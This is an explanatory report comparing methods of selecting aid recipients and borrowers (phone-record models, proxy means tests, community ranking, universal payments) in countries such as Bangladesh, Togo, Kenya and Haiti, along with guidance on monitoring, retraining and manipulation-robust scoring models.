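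Among 535 households with phone records, 27% were ultra-poor. Selecting households by phone data identified 42% of the ultra-poor, compared with 45% using consumption, 49% using an asset index and 55% using all three. The researchers then added 472 households without phones and weighted the sample to match the villages, where 84% of households had a phone. In this weighted sample, only 5.5% of households were ultra-poor, and each method could select only that share.

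| Method | Ultra-poor households missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 95% | 0.50 |
| Asset index | 90% | 0.72 |
| Consumption | 85% | 0.70 |
| Phone data, households without phones first | 89% | 0.68 |
| Phone data, households without phones last | 88% | 0.51 |

Phone data achieve nearly the same AUC as a survey if households without phones are ranked first. But the phone data would not affect who was selected for a programme this small, because 16% of households had no phone and the programme had places for only 5.5%. Every place would go to a household without a phone, and the agency would be choosing among those households by lottery, which needs no model. People might also start hiding their phones once they learned the rule.

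The study had records from only one phone company. When the researchers included every surveyed household, most of which had no matching records, the AUC for phone data fell to about 0.5, whether they ranked households with or without records first. An agency therefore needs records from all the main networks before it relies on this method.

### Phone data, surveys and community selection

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared all three approaches in southern Bangladesh, where a programme paid about $300 to each of the poorest 21% of households. They measured consumption in 5,006 households and obtained phone records from all four networks. They also held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods, at which 12 to 25 residents agreed which households were the poorest fifth.

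| Method | Poorest 21% missed |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 79% |
| Poorest areas | 76% |
| Community meeting | 74% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 69% |
| Phone-based model | 68% |
| Ten-question poverty score | 58% |
| Proxy means test | 48% |

A lack of phones doesn't explain the phone model's weak result, because 96% of households had a phone and those without one were no poorer on average. Phone selection did nearly as well as neighbours' ratings, but the share of the poorest households it missed was 20 percentage points higher than with the proxy means test. GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the programme with the government, nevertheless wrote that phone selection "matched survey-based methods".

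The phone model's advantage is its low cost. The Afghan study put the typical cost per household screened at $4 for a proxy means test and $2.20 for community selection. It treated phone screening as almost free, but this leaves out the fixed cost of building the model and any cost of asking for consent. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that proxy means tests are used to select recipients in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries, yet little research has compared the benefit of improving the tests with that of spending more on aid.

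Suppose an agency has B dollars for each household it screens. With the Bangladeshi accuracy figures, a proxy means test that costs $4 per household would deliver 0.52 × (B − 4) to the poorest fifth, and a phone model would deliver 0.32 × B. The two are equal when B is $10.40. Below that, the phone model delivers more because the survey uses up too much of the budget. Novissi's rural budget was about $26 per registrant, so by this measure a survey would have been worth the money if there had been time for one. Aiken and colleagues analysed Bangladesh and Togo in more detail and estimated that phone selection would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

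### The case for paying everyone

Critics of targeting, such as the social policy specialist Stephen Kidd, argue that it misses most of the people who should benefit and destroys trust. They favour universal schemes, which pay everyone in a broad group, such as all children or all older people. A Church of Sweden study of 42 schemes in 25 countries compared each scheme with its own intended group. Only four of the schemes were universal, so the study provides limited evidence for comparing the two approaches.

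A high exclusion error doesn't by itself show that a method is bad. A lottery that covers 10% of people misses 90% of any group, so an error of 80% in a programme that size would be twice as good as chance. In the Afghan study, selection by consumption missed 55% of ultra-poor households when there were places for 27% of households, and 85% when there were places for 5.5%. Its AUC hardly changed (0.71 and 0.70). A fairer measure is the share of a lottery's misses that a method avoids:

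1 − exclusion error ÷ (1 − coverage)

Selecting farm workers in a simulation in Togo and using a proxy means test in a Bangladeshi programme each missed 48% of the intended group. But the simulation covered 29% of people and the programme covered 21%. Compared with a lottery covering the same share of people, selecting farm workers therefore reduced misses by 32%, and the proxy means test reduced them by 39%.

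A 2004 review cited in the Bangladesh study found that a quarter of poverty-targeted programmes gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. The critics are also right that a small programme leaves out most poor people however well it chooses. That is a reason to raise the budget, but it doesn't help an agency decide how to spend the budget it has.

Defenders of targeting start from that fixed budget. The Bangladeshi programme had about $63 for every household in the area (21% of $300). If we ignore the cost of screening, the options compare as follows:

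| Method | Share of the poorest 21% paid | Payment | Average for the poorest 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | $300 | $156 |
| Phone-based model | 32% | $300 | $96 |
| Community meeting | 26% | $300 | $78 |
| Universal payment | 100% | $63 | $63 |

Almost half of the poorest households get nothing under the proxy means test, which averages hide. The Togo study allowed for this by counting an extra dollar as worth more to a poorer person. It valued each person's consumption y plus benefit b at (y + b)^(1−ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ), with ρ set to 3, so an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. Targeting still beat a universal payment, provided the programme chose a sensible number of recipients. The calculation covered only people who had registered or whose phones had records, and it left out the value of trust.

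The disagreement is therefore partly political. A universal scheme in Bangladesh would need about 2.5 times the budget to give the poorest fifth as much on average as the proxy means test did. Universal schemes may get larger budgets because more voters benefit, but none of these comparisons tests whether their budgets would be that much larger.

### When communities define poverty differently

Some apparent errors are disagreements about who is poor. In Bangladesh, community meetings were more likely than the other two main methods to choose widows and widowers. The organisers had asked the meetings for households with the lowest socio-economic status, but the researchers judged the choices by consumption. *Community concepts of poverty* reports that in Ghana, income tests and proxy means tests agreed with each other more than either did with villagers' own rankings. Tan and colleagues describe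 a school of thought that people who live in poverty should help to define it.

A different definition of poverty doesn't fully explain the poor results of the Bangladeshi meetings, though. The choices made at the meetings matched households' own opinions of their wealth only slightly better than they matched consumption, and the proxy means test matched those opinions more closely.

Follett and Henderson (2022) describe other drawbacks in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*. Ranking exercises in Burkina Faso took half a day per community, people may feel ashamed when neighbours publicly call them poor, and local elites can influence who is chosen. Formulas also cause resentment, and proxy means tests have led to social unrest where people found them opaque, inaccurate or at odds with local ideas of poverty.

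One proposed method is to hold ranking exercises in a sample of villages, fit a formula to the rankings, remove the estimated influence of elite connections, and apply the formula elsewhere. In data from Burkina Faso and Indonesia, the formula predicted community rankings more accurately than a proxy means test predicts spending. This shows that a formula can reproduce local judgements, but not that those judgements identify the people in greatest need. Researchers tried a simpler combination in Indonesia, in which communities nominated one and a half times as many households as the programme could pay and a proxy means test then narrowed the list.

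Kenya's experience shows how local selection can go wrong. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim, Mbau and colleagues, 2026) examines a scheme that gave poor households free health insurance from 2020 to 2022. The national government planned to use a standard proxy means test, but its tools weren't ready and the counties wanted control. So each county got a quota and chose households in its own way, often through village elders and health volunteers. One official said a person could qualify as poor in Nyeri but not in Uasin Gishu. At one point, just before Christmas, counties had 24 hours to submit their lists. Some staff registered people in markets instead of visiting homes, and signed up people who already had insurance.

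The scheme enrolled 882,291 households, but fewer than half completed the biometric registration needed to use it easily. Officials described mistrust and stigma, so a programme can lose people's trust even if it doesn't use a formula. They were also wary of the proxy means test that now sets Kenya's insurance premiums. They expected people to tell each other which answers produce the lowest charge, and warned that the poorest often have no phone and can't give up a day's work for an assessment.

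Maritim and colleagues interviewed 23 people and held a workshop with 57, mostly officials and others involved in running such programmes. They explain how selection broke down, but they didn't measure how many poor households each county missed or ask those households what they thought. They recommend combining a standard tool with community checks.

### Which option to choose

The right choice depends partly on how common poverty is. *Identifying the poor for premium exemption* recommends choosing whole areas where most people are poor. Where few are, it recommends proxy means tests in cities and community ranking in rural places, but it warns against community ranking where neighbours have weak ties. Choosing by area avoids exclusion error only inside the chosen areas, as the Togo results show, although the paper lists the method as having none.

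| Option | Better choice when | Check before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal payment | Most of the group is poor, or the budget per person is too small to justify screening | Whether each person would get a useful amount |
| Whole districts | Poverty is concentrated and aid is urgent | How many poor people live elsewhere |
| Occupation or another simple category | A reliable list already exists and the category is closely tied to need | Whether it beats a lottery on recent survey data |
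| Proxy means test | The budget is large for each household screened and there are months to prepare | Accuracy on a recent survey, and whether people can appeal |
| Phone-based model | Aid is urgent, no registry exists, nearly everyone has a phone and all the main networks share records | How the programme will find people without phones |
| Community selection | Neighbours know each other well and the programme accepts local definitions of poverty | Influence of local leaders, stigma, and differences between villages |
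| Community nominations plus a formula | Local knowledge is good but the programme needs a common standard | Whether communities leave out poor households before the formula can score them |

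## Keeping a model accurate after launch

A model that beats the alternatives at launch can fall behind them within a few years. Its accuracy may fall gradually as records and formulas age, or suddenly when a shock changes people's incomes. It may also fall because people change their behaviour to get a better result. Operators usually respond by retraining the model, but in each case that alone is often not enough.

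### Gradual ageing

*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used ten years of national surveys from four African countries to measure how fast proxy means tests lose accuracy. With up-to-date data, inclusion and exclusion errors averaged 42.4%, so a programme with a fixed number of places would miss that share of the households that should qualify. These errors rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year without an update. Aiken and colleagues' later summary of the paper covers six countries and puts the loss of accuracy at 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

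Programmes typically go five to eight years between updates to their eligibility test. If the error rises by 1.7 percentage points a year, a test that initially misses 42.4% of the households that should qualify would miss 51% after five years and 56% after eight. In a programme with places for 30% of households, a lottery would miss 70% of those that should qualify, so eight years without an update would remove about half of the test's advantage over a lottery.

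Part of the loss comes from data decay, which happens when the agency's records of a household go out of date. A family listed with two rooms and a motorbike may since have sold the motorbike and had two more children. The rest comes from model decay, which happens when the same facts no longer predict the same level of consumption. For example, televisions may become so cheap that owning one is a weak sign of how much a household consumes. Aiken and colleagues found that data decay caused about three times as much loss as model decay, at about 1.3 points a year compared with 0.4.

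An agency that fits a new formula but applies it to an old registry will recover only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. That may be one reason the Palestinian Authority found so little to gain from a new formula in 2011. Kenya's premium formula, by contrast, comes from a 2021 survey, but households have answered its questions since late 2024, so model decay probably matters more there for now than outdated registry data.

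The agency can use a repeat survey, like the one suggested for Kenya's insurer, to separate errors caused by old answers from errors caused by an old formula. Suppose that after six years the old formula misses 53% of eligible households when it uses the registry's answers and 45% when it uses new answers, while a new formula using the new answers misses 42%. Of the 11-point difference between 53% and 42%, eight points then come from the old answers and three from the old formula.

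### Survey costs and the update interval

Updating more often raises survey costs but reduces the amount of aid that goes to the wrong households. Aiken and colleagues weighed this trade-off using survey costs from several countries and concluded that most programmes should update both the registry and the formula every one to three years.

A simplified calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let C be the cost of an update per registered household, B the yearly aid budget per registered household, g the yearly rise in error and T the number of years between updates. The extra error starts at zero and grows to g × T, so it averages half of that. The yearly cost per household is

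C ÷ T + B × g × T ÷ 2

which is lowest when T = √(2C ÷ (B × g)).

Suppose an update costs $4 per household, the typical cost of a proxy means test in the Afghan study, and a programme pays 30% of households. With a grant of $100 a year, B is $30 and the best interval is about four years. With a grant of $400, B is $120 and the best interval is about two years.

| Years between updates | Yearly survey cost | Aid misdirected, $100 grant | Total | Aid misdirected, $400 grant | Total |
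|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.00 | $0.51 | $2.51 | $2.04 | $4.04 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $1.02 | $2.02 | $4.08 | $5.08 |
| 8 | $0.50 | $2.04 | $2.54 | $8.16 | $8.66 |

This calculation treats every misdirected dollar as wasted. If a dollar is worth half as much to the household that wrongly gets it as to the one that should have received it, the best intervals lengthen to 5.6 and 2.8 years.

The agency can also update the registry and the formula on different schedules. Suppose revisiting all one million households in a registry costs $4 million, and a new consumption survey of a sample, used to update the formula, costs $500,000. If the accuracy losses from outdated household data and an outdated formula simply add up, after four years the visits would recover about 5.1 points of accuracy and the new formula 1.7. The new formula costs less than half as much per point, so an agency short of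 money could start there.

### An ageing phone model in Haiti

Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, tested how accurate a model that estimates wealth from phone records remained over time in Haiti. They combined a 2018 national survey, an April 2021 phone survey of some of the same people, and records from a phone company with about 75% of the market. For 505 people, they had phone records and an index of 14 household assets from both periods.

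| Model trained on | Tested on | Correlation with the asset index |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | First survey | 0.44 |
| First survey | Second survey | 0.37 |
| Second survey | Second survey | 0.32 |

The old model did worse on the second survey than on the first, but a newly trained model did even worse. This contradicts the paper's abstract, in which the old model is 15–30% less accurate than a new one. That range fits the old model's decline from its score on the first survey.

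The comparison probably favours the old model, because it was trained on the 2018 wealth of the same 505 people, and many who were well off then still were in 2021. The new model was tested on people outside its training data. Each correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.08, so some of the decline could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show whether retraining would have helped.

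Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues suggest some reasons for the decline. Only 41% of the poorest fifth in 2018 were still in that group in 2021. The researchers also suspect that people moved their calls and texts to WhatsApp, though they haven't yet measured this. A phone company can see how much data an app uses but not whom the customer contacts, so this would be missingness shift.

Poor accuracy in rural areas was a bigger weakness than the model's ageing. In a larger group of 1,129 people from the first survey, the rank correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.37 in urban areas and 0.04 in rural ones. Only 124 of these people were rural, so the rural figure is uncertain, but the model may have had almost no accuracy in rural areas even when it was new.

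### Shocks that slow-moving inputs miss

Haiti's second survey took place a year into the pandemic, so some of the decline may reflect a sudden shock. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a competition that tested models across the same shock. Participants trained models on three household surveys that measured consumption, then predicted poverty in three newer surveys whose consumption figures the organisers had hidden. They received feedback on data from 2015–2018, but the final ranking used data from 2022.

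Models that relied on education, housing and employment often predicted that poverty had fallen when it had risen. If a bricklayer earns 20,000 shillings a month and prices rise by 25% while his wage stays the same, his pay buys a fifth less. But he still has a job, an iron roof and a radio, so the model's estimate doesn't change. If some of his neighbours have meanwhile replaced their thatched roofs or sent a child to secondary school, the model will estimate that the neighbourhood has become richer.

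Choosing a model was also hard. Nearly half the participants had built a better model than the one they submitted. Of those whose best model would have put them in the top ten, only one finished there. Teams that did well on the feedback data often did well overall, but small differences between models frequently disappeared or reversed in 2022. Operators should therefore treat models with nearly equal test scores as tied and, if they have data from a bad year, include it in the test.

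A more complex model doesn't make up for missing information. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* compares linear regression with three machine-learning methods in Uganda, Afghanistan and Rwanda. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the Covid lockdowns, but models that used only inputs that change slowly predicted a fall. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3% to 54.5% over about five years, but those models predicted 34–43%.

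Adding questions whose answers change quickly made a large difference. These include whether the household ate meat or sugar in the past week, had enough food, or had anyone in work recently, and how it rates its own economic situation. With these inputs, linear regression estimated 21.2% for Uganda and 53.3% for Afghanistan. In Rwanda, where living standards were rising, models did well without the extra questions. The World Bank presents these countries as illustrations from a larger project, so they don't show how often the method works.

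The method also works only if the link between the new answers and consumption stays stable. If a cattle disease doubles the price of meat, families may stop eating it without having become much poorer. In a farming district, the answers depend on how long ago the harvest was. It is safer to ask about several foods and to repeat the survey in the same season.

A model can estimate the poverty rate correctly and still misidentify which households are poor. If everyone's consumption falls by a fifth, the ranking of households stays the same, and an aid programme with a fixed number of places can keep its list. But an insurer that charges a share of income would need to lower its estimates. If only casual labourers lose income, the ranking changes too, and lowering everyone's estimate by the same amount won't correct it. After a shock, the operator should survey a random sample of households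 and check both the average error and the ranking.

### When people respond to the model

Questions whose answers change quickly work well in an anonymous survey, but a family has a reason to deny eating meat if it knows that its insurance premium depends on the answer. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an Indonesian experiment in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. They also cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for social programmes and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

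Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment in Nairobi and published revised results in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, much as a loan app does. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people based on what it predicted about them.

In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These payments showed how hard each behaviour is to change. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs a person ½ × c × d², where c is higher for harder behaviours. If the app pays β for each unit, the person gains most by changing it by

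d = β ÷ c

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra per week at 1 shilling each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People differ in how easily they can change their behaviour, so an operator can't correct for extra texts by subtracting the same number, such as 29, from everyone's count. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so a score that rises with the number of texts sent partly measures skill at raising the score.

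The researchers' solution was to choose the model's weights with these responses in mind. For a single input, a standard model chooses the constant α and weight β that minimise the average of (y − α − β × x)², where x is a person's usual behaviour and y is the right payment. The robust model minimises the average of

(y − α − β × (x + β ÷ c))²

with c varying between people. This tends to reduce the weight on behaviours that are easy to change. When the task was to predict income, the penalty for each text sent fell from 0.395 to 0.107 shillings, while the reward for each call made fell only from 0.625 to 0.542.

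In the last stage, participants saw offers such as "Earn up to 1000 Ksh" if the app guessed that they had a high income. The app randomly used the standard or the robust model, and either kept the formula secret or showed it with a calculator. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, across all the characteristics the app tried to predict:

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
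| Expected if nobody changed their behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard model's formula raised its error by 23%. When they were shown the robust model's formula instead, the error was 9.3% higher than that of the standard model with its formula kept secret. An operator that must explain its decisions can therefore avoid much of the loss of accuracy by planning for how people will respond.

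The experiment is better evidence that people respond to a formula than of how much a real lender would lose. The models were weak from the start, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. The researchers had also predicted that showing people the standard formula would raise its error to $7.78, but people gamed it much less than expected. All the participants could travel to an office in Nairobi, and texts and calls may be easier or harder to change in a village. The results also include only weeks in which people uploaded their data on time, which patchy internet made difficult, according to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

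Secrecy worked fairly well over this short period. When people didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what it rewarded. But secrecy can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Retraining can fail too. Suppose a model rewards people for sending texts, so they send more and texts stop predicting income. The retrained model gives texts no weight, people return to their old habits, and texts become predictive again, so the next model rewards them. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, each new model looked accurate on its training data but did very badly in use, even after 1,000 rounds. They chose the settings to show how large the damage could be. Retraining does stabilize in other cases,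 especially when it uses data from all earlier rounds.

Few lenders could run a 1,557-person experiment first. A cheaper option is to survey people about how much they would change each behaviour for a given payment. In the researchers' calculations, such a survey gave about four-fifths of the robust model's benefit when predicting income, but none when predicting intelligence. Lenders should at least ask which inputs a borrower could change in an afternoon.

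### How Nairobi lenders respond

Two traders who send the same 10,000 shillings back and forth ten times will each show receipts of 100,000 shillings without selling anything. The Kenyan bank that capped how far account activity could raise a loan limit has other defences against this. A data scientist there told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the credit bureau's score makes up 85% of a customer's final score and the bank's own score makes up the other 15%. The bank also checks what the customer can afford, and might lend 1,000 shillings to someone who could afford 1,500. Relying on the bureau makes the score harder to game but gives less weight to the records of a trader who has never had a formal loan.

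Some of the things people do to raise their credit scores can also make them more likely to repay. In a survey cited by Björkegren and colleagues, people in Kenya and Tanzania listed getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts, and a borrower with more savings may be more likely to repay. To distinguish such changes from those that only raise the score, the lender can compare the repayment rates of people whose model inputs recently improved with those of people who have had the same values for a long time.

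Rules against fraud can also do more harm in some places than in others. The rule described earlier flags a handset after many loan applications from several numbers. Suppose that fraudsters use 50 of every 10,000 handsets in both a city and a rural district, and that the rule flags 45 of those 50, along with a tenth of the handsets that families or neighbours share.

| Per 10,000 handsets | City | Rural district |
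|---|---|---|
| Shared handsets | 200 | 1,500 |
| Shared handsets wrongly flagged | 20 | 150 |
| Fraudsters' handsets flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 23% |

A lender that tested the rule only in the city would reject many honest rural borrowers. It could instead ask flagged applicants to prove that they are different people.

### A monitoring schedule

| When | What to measure, separately for urban and rural users | What it can miss |
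|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Changes in each input, for example with the population stability index, and the share of blanks | Whether predictions have become worse |
| Monthly | Predicted and actual outcomes for cases old enough to judge | People the model rejected |
| Monthly | Fresh outcomes from a small random sample, whatever the model predicted | Changes in small subgroups |
| Yearly | Age of stored answers, and accuracy compared with a simple rule | Sudden changes between reviews |

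If many people use cash, the operator should also report results for cash-heavy and mostly digital users separately. The operator should run the weekly check after late records have arrived.

When a lender checks its default rate each month, it should group loans by the month it made them. Suppose 12% of loans default within a year, and the lender has 1,000 year-old loans and 1,000 from last week. Only 120 of the 2,000 have defaulted, because the new loans have not had time to, so the default rate looks like 6%. A fast-growing lender that mixes old and new loans can therefore miss a serious rise in defaults.

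The lender should track both the average default rate and how well the model ranks borrowers. A product lead at a Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues about scorecards with a Gini coefficient of 80–85% that later led to default rates of up to 30%. The Gini coefficient here is 2 × AUC − 1, so it measures only ranking and can be high even when many borrowers default.

The random sample covers people whose outcomes the operator would not otherwise see, such as rejected applicants. With the error assumed earlier for rural Kenya, an insurer that interviewed 50 rural households a month could estimate the average error to within about 13% after one month and about 7% after three months, when it would have interviewed 150 households.

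Firms differ in how often they update their models. One large Kenyan bank has at least 25 scoring models and updates the ones for existing customers every month, in all its loan categories. Moonshot has at least 15 models and updates them less regularly. Its data scientist said the firm concentrates on understanding borrowers' psychology. The interviews don't show which practice works better.

The best interval between updates depends partly on how long outcomes take to arrive. A lender that makes seven-day loans can learn a lot in a month. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that if default takes 12 months to establish, even the newest training data are a year old when the model goes into use. In that case, a monthly update adds only one more month of year-old loans.

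Amed and colleagues propose comparing the current loan-default model, the "champion", with newly trained "challengers" every month. Lenders would test the models on loans made after those in the training data and use the best one. On peer-to-peer, business and car loans, models built from decision trees were best at identifying defaulters but needed frequent updates. Logistic regression and neural networks lost more accuracy over time.

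If the lender compares models often, it can also end up replacing a good model with one that scored higher by chance. When five challengers are only as good as the current model, at least one will usually score higher on a limited sample. Before switching, the lender should require a clear improvement and check that the challenger is no worse for rural users.

Before launch, the operator should write down what will trigger each response. For example, if a model predicts a 12% default rate for a month's 1,000 loans and is still accurate, the actual rate will usually be between 10% and 14%. A rate of 15% is outside that range, but chance alone will put about one month in 20 outside it, so the operator can reasonably wait for a second month unless the error is very large.

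| Trigger in either the urban or the rural group | Response |
|---|---|
| Average predictions are too high or too low for two months running, but the ranking is as good as at launch | Recalibrate that group's predictions |
| The ranking has become worse by more than chance would explain | Check for old answers and missing inputs, then refresh the data or retrain |
| An input changes sharply after people learn that it counts, and it predicts the outcome less well | Reduce its weight or remove it before retraining |
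| Food prices jump, a harvest fails or a lockdown begins | Start an emergency survey, and put off raising charges or removing people from aid until the results arrive |
| The model is no better than the simple rule | Stop using the model for that group and switch to the rule |

The operator should also name someone who can stop the model without waiting for a replacement model, and keep the simple rule ready to run instead. If the model has been overcharging people or wrongly refusing them, that person should have a list of past decisions to correct.
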